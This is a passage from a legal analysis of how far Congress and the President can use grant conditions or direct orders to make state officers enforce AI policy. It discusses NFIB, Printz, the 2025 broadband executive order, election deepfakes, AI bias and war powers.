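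Seven justices found the threat to states' Medicaid funding unconstitutional. In the controlling opinion, Chief Justice Roberts called it "a gun to the head" and contrasted it with *Dole*, where South Dakota stood to lose less than half of 1% of its budget and so had a real choice. Medicaid accounted for over 20% of the average state's budget, and federal money covered 50% to 83% of that, so a state that refused the condition could lose more than 10% of its budget.

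He did not draw a line between those figures. He also relied on Congress's use of money for an established program to make states join what he considered a new one. The law professor Samuel Bagenstos argued in 2013 that this was the main basis for the decision. On his reading, the problem arises when Congress uses an entrenched program as leverage for a separate one, and a large sum is not coercive by itself. This reading explains the result better than the percentages alone, since Congress could surely abolish or reduce Medicaid.

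The Court left the expansion in place but barred the federal government from withholding a state's existing Medicaid funds for refusing it. States could therefore decline, and ten still had not expanded Medicaid in 2025.

### The sample statute as a grant condition

Congress could write the second clause of the sample statute this way: "A state that accepts an AI safety grant shall use it to review the safety plans of large developers that do business in the state, and shall report its findings each year. A state that stops reviewing plans shall return the unspent money." This wording tells states clearly what they are agreeing to, as *Pennhurst* requires. A promise to "support national AI safety policy" would be too vague, because a state could not tell whether it had agreed to review plans, pass laws or provide police.

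The table applies the same duty to a hypothetical state that spends $40 billion a year, and varies only what the state would lose by refusing.

| Money lost | Amount | Share of budget | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new AI safety grant | $4 million | 0.01% | Valid |
| 5% of federal highway money | $45 million | 0.11% | Not coercive, but AI safety plans have little to do with highways |
| All federal school aid | $1.2 billion | 3% | Doubtful, because the money supports an established and unrelated program |
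| All federal Medicaid money | $8 billion | 20% | Invalid |

The first version is lawful because, as under the contracts O'Connor suggested in *Printz*, the state has agreed to the work and can stop.

A lawful grant could still be poor value. A $4 million grant would pay for about eleven technical employees, based on the Institute for Progress's estimate of what each one costs. Giving the same grant to all fifty states would cost $200 million a year, more than twice what the think tank believes a fully capable CAISI would need, and the states would mostly be reading the same plans. Grants make more sense for checking the hospitals, landlords and employers that use AI, because each state has different ones.

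### The December 2025 order on broadband money

President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025, is the largest recent attempt to use federal money to influence state AI policy, but it aims to discourage states from regulating AI, not to have them enforce federal rules. It made some broadband funding depend on what a state's AI laws contain.

The money comes from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which Congress created in 2021 with about $42.5 billion to bring fast internet to places that lack it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, runs the program. In 2025, NTIA changed its rules to favor cheaper projects, which left a large sum that states did not need for construction.

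The order threatened only the part of the $42.5 billion left over after construction. Within 90 days, while the Commerce Department was identifying "onerous" state AI laws, NTIA was to issue a notice making states with such laws ineligible for that money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". The order also told other agencies to consider whether they could make discretionary grants conditional on a state either having no such law or agreeing not to enforce one while it received the money.

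The 90 days ended in March 2026, but the leftover money was still on hold months later. At a House hearing on June 30, NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, promised guidance "this summer" on about $20 billion in delayed funds, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). On September 30, six senators from both parties were still asking for the guidance, according to Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). The delay put pressure on states even without a final condition, because a legislature considering an AI bill could not know whether the bill would cost the state its share.

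No court is known to have ruled on the AI condition. A state that sued before NTIA applied the condition to anyone might have trouble showing that it was harmed.

A dispute over California's construction money shows what may happen once the terms are final. The state had until November 1, 2026, to accept a $1.42 billion grant. Accepting it would bar the state from enforcing its internet regulations for 14 years, according to Dayen (2026) in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*. Those regulations include its net neutrality law, which stops internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic. Neenan (2026) reported in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* that consumer advocates and telecom lawyers urged the state to refuse.

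California accepted federal broadband money but said it would stand by its net neutrality law, according to *California accepts big broadband money from Trump* (Johnson, 2026). Two days later, a letter from the state's utility commission had not changed NTIA's position, according to *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026).

An AI condition could lead to the same standoff as the California dispute, which is not about AI. A state that signs while rejecting a term cannot easily claim that the term surprised it. It can still argue that NTIA had no authority to impose the term, and the state's acceptance would not give the agency a power that Congress had withheld.

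### Could Congress set the AI condition?

If Congress itself passed a law offering new broadband money only to states without certain AI laws, the law would probably be constitutional. A state could keep its AI laws by declining the money, so the condition would not be the kind of command that *Murphy* forbids.

The amounts are also unlikely to be coercive. The government originally set aside about $1.86 billion for California, so roughly $440 million would be left after the construction grant. This one-time sum equals about 0.14% of the state's $321 billion budget for 2025–26. The share would be larger in small rural states, but unlike Medicaid, broadband grants are not an established source of income that regular state services depend on.

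The connection between broadband and AI laws is the weakest part of the case for the condition. The executive order asserts that conflicting state AI laws threaten broadband projects and the growth of AI applications that need fast networks. This is plausible for a law that restricts data centers or network equipment, but a rule against biased hiring software has no obvious effect on laying cable. Still, the test in *Dole* is loose. The Supreme Court accepted the link between the drinking age and highway funds in that case, and it might accept this one, especially if Congress had held hearings and explained the connection.

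Congress would have more trouble adding the condition to money that states had already accepted. Roberts wrote in *NFIB* that Congress may not surprise states with "retroactive" conditions. The 2021 law did not mention AI regulation, and states spent years preparing their plans under it.

### Could the President set it alone?

The Constitution gives the spending power to Congress, so the President needs a statute that authorizes any condition he places on federal money. The Ninth Circuit applied this principle in *City and County of San Francisco v. Trump* (2018), which concerned an order to withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration enforcement. The court held that the President could not withhold appropriated money to pursue policies Congress had not adopted. The government pointed out that the order applied only as far as the law allowed, but the court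 refused to uphold it on that basis because its whole purpose was to withhold the money.

States have won similar cases more recently. In June 2025, a federal judge in Rhode Island stopped the Transportation Department from requiring twenty states to help with immigration enforcement as a condition of transport grants. The judge found that Congress had not authorized the condition and that it was unrelated to the grants' purpose.

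The government's best argument is that Congress gave NTIA broad discretion over broadband money. The 2021 law lists how states may use the grants and lets the agency approve other uses that serve the program's goals. The government could argue that this authority includes deciding whether a state's laws would undermine those uses. It could also cite the Second Circuit, which in 2020 upheld immigration conditions on police grants because it read the grant statutes as authorizing them.

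That argument is probably not strong enough. A power to approve how a state spends money is different from a power to disqualify the state because of its laws on another subject. *Pennhurst* also requires Congress to state conditions clearly, and an agency may not be able to supply that clarity later. The Eleventh Circuit held in 2023 that the Treasury Department could not fix a vague condition on pandemic aid with a clarifying regulation. The government's case is harder under the 2021 broadband law because that law contains no AI condition to clarify.

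Congress's decisions also count against the order. Five months before the President signed it, the Senate almost unanimously dropped the moratorium on state AI laws, which by then was tied to broadband money. A failed proposal does not change existing law, but this one makes it difficult to claim that Congress had already given NTIA the power to impose such a condition.

A state that wants to challenge the condition should do so as soon as NTIA publishes it. In an interim order in August 2025, the Supreme Court indicated that researchers who had lost federal health grants had to seek the money in a specialized claims court but could challenge the policy behind the cuts in an ordinary federal court. A state that waited until NTIA denied its funds might have to split its case in the same way.

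## Constitutional powers that may allow direct orders to state officers

The Brady Act rested on the Commerce Clause, and so would most federal rules for AI companies. Justice Scalia, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Printz*, found no sign that the early Congresses thought they could command state executives without "a particularized constitutional authorization". That wording leaves room for orders that rest on other parts of the Constitution. A few clauses expressly impose duties on states. For others, such as the power to raise an army, lawyers have to argue that the states gave up their right to refuse when they joined the Union.

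### Federal elections

The Elections Clause in Article I is the strongest exception that could matter for AI. Under it, each state's legislature "shall" set the times, places and manner of electing senators and representatives, and Congress may "make or alter" nearly all of those rules.

Congress used this power in the National Voter Registration Act of 1993, often called the motor voter law. States had to let people register to vote while applying for a driver's license, accept mailed registrations without a notary's stamp, and offer registration in welfare offices. They could no longer remove people from the federal rolls just for not voting. Illinois refused to comply, citing *New York v. United States* to argue that Congress was making it run a federal program at its own expense.

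In *Association of Community Organizations for Reform Now v. Edgar* (1995), the Seventh Circuit ruled against Illinois. Chief Judge Richard Posner agreed that the Constitution mostly limits what states may do and seldom requires them to act, but he read the Elections Clause as an exception. Under that clause, a state can't refuse to run congressional elections and leave Congress to hire registrars and find polling places. The state has to do that work, implicitly at its own cost. When Congress changes the rules, the state is still running its own system, so its officers carry out the changes at the state's expense.

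California also challenged the law and lost. A federal trial court upheld it in March 1995 and gave the state ten days to present a plan for complying, according to *Wilson v. USA*, a case summary from the Federal Election Commission. An appeals court agreed that July.

These rulings came two years before *Printz*, but they fit its reasoning, and Scalia later took a similar view of the clause. In *Arizona v. Inter Tribal Council of Arizona, Inc.* (2013), Arizona had told its officials to reject any federal voter registration form that came without documentary proof of citizenship, though applicants swear on the form that they are citizens. The Supreme Court held 7–2 that Arizona had to accept the form as sufficient. Scalia wrote that the clause imposes a duty on the states and gives Congress the power to alter or replace their rules. The Framers wanted to guard against a state refusing to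 hold congressional elections at all. The dispute was over preemption, not commandeering, but Arizona's officials still had to process voters' forms on federal terms.

Scalia noted that the Elections Clause lets Congress regulate how federal elections are held but not who may vote in them. Courts have recognized a similar power over presidential elections, but the clause does not cover races for governor or the state legislature. Posner doubted that Congress could turn every state employee into a full-time voter registrar. He also struck out the part of the trial judge's order that would have made Illinois give one official "all necessary powers" to comply, because he thought a simple order to obey the law was enough unless Illinois defied it.

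### Deepfakes in congressional races

Suppose Congress writes: "A chief election officer who learns of an AI-made recording that gives voters a false date or place for a congressional election shall publish a correction within 24 hours." This law would almost certainly be valid, because telling voters when and where to vote is part of running an election, and Congress would only be setting a deadline for it.

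The Elections Clause is less certain to support a broader duty, such as requiring a state's chief election officer to investigate deepfakes of congressional candidates and fine the people who distribute them. The government could point out that in 1932 the Supreme Court read the clause to allow "a complete code for congressional elections", including the prevention of fraud. The state would reply that judging what strangers post online is far from registering voters or counting ballots. The government's argument is stronger for fake recordings about how to vote than for a fake video of a candidate insulting farmers.

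The First Amendment may be a bigger obstacle than *Printz*, because Congress can't order state officers to enforce an unconstitutional ban on speech. In 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes because it restricted too much protected speech.

Congress has so far considered milder measures. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which Senator Amy Klobuchar reintroduced in 2025, would prohibit people, political committees and other entities from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-made audio or video of federal candidates to influence an election or raise money. A candidate depicted in the material could sue. The bill regulates people who spread deepfakes and assigns no duties to state officers. A 2024 bill on election offices' use of AI, the Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act, called only for voluntary federal guidelines,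 although Congress could probably have made many of them mandatory for congressional elections.

### Returning fugitives

The Extradition Clause in Article IV explicitly places a duty on state executives. When a person charged with a crime in one state flees to another, the second state must hand that person over if the governor of the first state asks.

For more than a century, federal courts could not enforce this duty. In 1861, just before the Civil War, the Supreme Court held that Ohio's governor had a duty to surrender a man accused of helping a slave escape, but that no federal court could make him do it. The Court overruled the second holding in *Puerto Rico v. Branstad* (1987). In that case, Ronald Calder had gone home to Iowa after being charged with murder in Puerto Rico for hitting a couple with his car and killing the wife, and two successive Iowa governors refused to send him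 back.

In the *Puerto Rico v. Branstad* opinion on FindLaw, Justice Marshall wrote that the Constitution itself imposes the duty to extradite, so courts have "no need to weigh" it against the powers that the Tenth Amendment reserves to the states. But Puerto Rico is not a state, so the Court based its ruling on the Extradition Act of 1793, which also covers territories. The case is slightly hard to square with *Printz* because the Act commands governors in a situation that the Extradition Clause may not cover. Justice Scalia noted in 1987 that nobody had questioned Congress's power to do this.

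The Extradition Clause is mandatory but of little use for regulating AI. It applies to people who flee from one state to another, so it does not reach companies. The Supreme Court held in 1903 that a fugitive must have been in the state where the crime took place. A swindler who clones a voice to defraud a retiree in Montana without leaving Iowa therefore falls outside the clause, though Iowa's own law may allow extradition.

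### Discrimination by AI systems

After the Civil War, the Thirteenth, Fourteenth and Fifteenth Amendments abolished slavery, guaranteed equal protection of the laws and barred racial discrimination in voting. Congress may enforce each amendment "by appropriate legislation". Because the Fourteenth and Fifteenth restrict the states directly, Congress can enforce them against state officers. In *Ex parte Virginia* (1880), the Supreme Court upheld the federal indictment of a county judge accused of keeping Black men off juries, and rejected the argument that the prosecution invaded state sovereignty.

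Congress could therefore require police departments to test facial recognition systems for racial bias before relying on them for arrests. It could also let people collect damages from the state if a department violated their rights, because Congress may override states' immunity from lawsuits to enforce the Fourteenth Amendment.

Congress would need evidence of constitutional violations to justify such a law. In *City of Boerne v. Flores*, the Court held that a law enforcing the Fourteenth Amendment must be congruent and proportional to the constitutional violations it prevents or remedies. The amendment's equal protection guarantee forbids intentional racial discrimination, but a biased model often produces unequal results that nobody intended. Congress may prohibit somewhat more than the amendment itself does, but a few wrongful arrests based on bad matches might not justify a national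 rule. Evidence that police departments knew a system was biased and kept using it would strengthen the case considerably.

The Fifteenth Amendment could also support rules on AI in elections. The Justice Department's Supreme Court brief on the motor voter law raised the Fourteenth and Fifteenth Amendments as a possible second basis for the law. A ban on using AI to select voters of one race for removal from the rolls could rest on the Fifteenth Amendment. Unlike a rule based on the Elections Clause, the ban would also cover state races.

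Congress would find it much harder to justify making states police private companies, for example by requiring each state civil rights agency to audit the models that landlords use to screen tenants. Supporters could argue that a state denies equal protection when it leaves minority tenants exposed to discrimination. They could add that the Thirteenth Amendment reaches private conduct, since the Court held in 1968 that it lets Congress ban racial discrimination in the sale and rental of housing.

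But a power to regulate landlords does not by itself include a power to order state auditors to enforce the rules. In *Printz*, Congress could regulate gun dealers but could not order sheriffs to run background checks on their customers. The Court held in *United States v. Morrison* (2000) that Congress cannot use the Fourteenth Amendment to reach purely private violence, and a state does not discriminate against anyone merely by having no program for auditing landlords. History also favors the states, since the Civil Rights Act of 1866 assigned enforcement to federal marshals, prosecutors and commissioners. The audit order would probably fail, except perhaps as a remedy against an agency that had been turning away complaints from tenants of one race.

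### Treaties and presidential orders

A treaty might one day require inspections of large AI data centers. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court let Congress carry out a treaty on migratory birds despite Missouri's claim that the Tenth Amendment left the birds to the states. Federal game wardens enforced that law, so the case does not show that Congress could have ordered Missouri's own wardens to enforce it. Another treaty the United States has joined requires police, including state and local police, to tell arrested foreigners that they may contact their consulate. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that requirement is commandeering.

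In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court considered what a president can do alone under that treaty. Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death without telling him of his right to contact the consulate. The International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review his case and those of about fifty other Mexicans. President George W. Bush then issued a memorandum declaring that state courts would carry out the ruling. Texas's highest criminal court refused.

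The Supreme Court sided with Texas, six to three. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the international ruling bound the United States under international law but was not automatically law in American courts. Only Congress could make it so, and the President could not take Congress's place. Roberts added that the government had not found any earlier case of a president giving such a directive to state courts.

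*Medellín* is about the President's power, so it leaves open what Congress could order under a treaty. Under *Medellín*, though, a president who signed an AI agreement with China could not use a memorandum to make state judges or police enforce it. An order to a state attorney general would have an even weaker legal basis than one to state judges, whom the Supremacy Clause expressly binds.

### Torres and the power to raise an army

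Le Roy Torres, a Texas state trooper and army reservist, came home from Iraq with lungs damaged by burning waste. He could no longer do his old job and asked Texas for a different one, but the state refused. Federal law requires employers, including states, to make reasonable efforts to accommodate returning service members, and lets those service members sue employers that don't.

In *Torres v. Texas Department of Public Safety* (2022), Texas claimed its usual immunity from private damages suits, but five Supreme Court justices made an exception for Congress's powers to raise armies and maintain a navy. Justice Breyer reasoned that the Constitution gives Congress military power in many connected clauses and denies most of it to the states. Before the Constitution, Congress had depended on the states for soldiers and had nearly lost the Revolutionary War as a result. He concluded that this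 federal power is "complete in itself", and that by ratifying the Constitution the states agreed their sovereignty would yield to it.

Some of this language reaches well beyond lawsuits. Breyer wrote that a state's consent can "never be a condition precedent" to Congress's use of the power. He cited a 1990 decision that let Congress send National Guard members to train abroad without their governors' consent. *Alden v. Maine*, the leading case on states' immunity in their own courts, had described private suits as a way to commandeer a state's "entire political machinery". A lawyer could argue that if states gave up their immunity from these suits where the army is concerned, they also gave up the protection *Printz* gives them against federal orders to their officers.

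The inference is possible but weak. Breyer never mentioned *Printz*. Texas had to follow the same rule as private employers in its treatment of Torres, and no Texas officer had to enforce anything against the public. Justice Thomas, dissenting for four justices, read the holding as limited to the army and navy clauses. He also disputed that military matters belong wholly to the federal government, noting that the Court had once upheld a state law on enlistment. The law professor Robert Leider made a similar objection after the oral argument, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog.

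*Torres* does not support an AI law based on the Commerce Clause. Breyer distinguished the commerce power because states also regulate commerce, which arguably makes the federal power incomplete.

### Could national security justify drafting state officers?

Suppose Congress declares that frontier AI is vital to national defense and adds this to the sample statute: "State police shall inspect every large developer's data centers each month and report any dangerous training run to the secretary of defense."

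The government would first have to show, not just assert, that the mandate is a military measure. The war powers can reach far into civilian life. In 1948 the Supreme Court upheld federal rent control under them after the fighting had ended, because the war had caused the housing shortage. An AI rule would have a real connection to defense if it applied to a company that trains models for the armed forces, or whose models a foreign army is trying to steal, but would look more like ordinary business regulation if it applied to every company that has trained a large model.

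Even a genuine military purpose might not allow Congress to give orders to state officers. In *Printz*, Stevens warned about emergencies and Scalia replied that President Wilson had asked governors for help, but the Brady Act was not a war measure, so their exchange did not settle the question. When the Court protected states from federal wage rules in 1976, it expressly left the war power out of its ruling, and it has never said whether the anti-commandeering rule applies to that power.

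The claim is most plausible in an emergency like the ones Stevens described. If a foreign army had used a stolen model to shut down the power grid, and only local police could reach the data centers in time, a court might well uphold a short-term order to guard the buildings. But a court would probably treat an order to carry out the monthly inspections as a federal regulatory program and strike it down. Federal inspectors could do that work, and state troopers are not trained to recognize a dangerous training run.

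The Constitution lets Congress provide for calling up the militia, now mainly the National Guard, to enforce federal law, put down insurrections and repel invasions. Guard members in federal service answer to the President instead of their governor, and the federal government pays them. They could protect a data center under attack, but the state police and a governor's civilian staff would remain outside the President's command.
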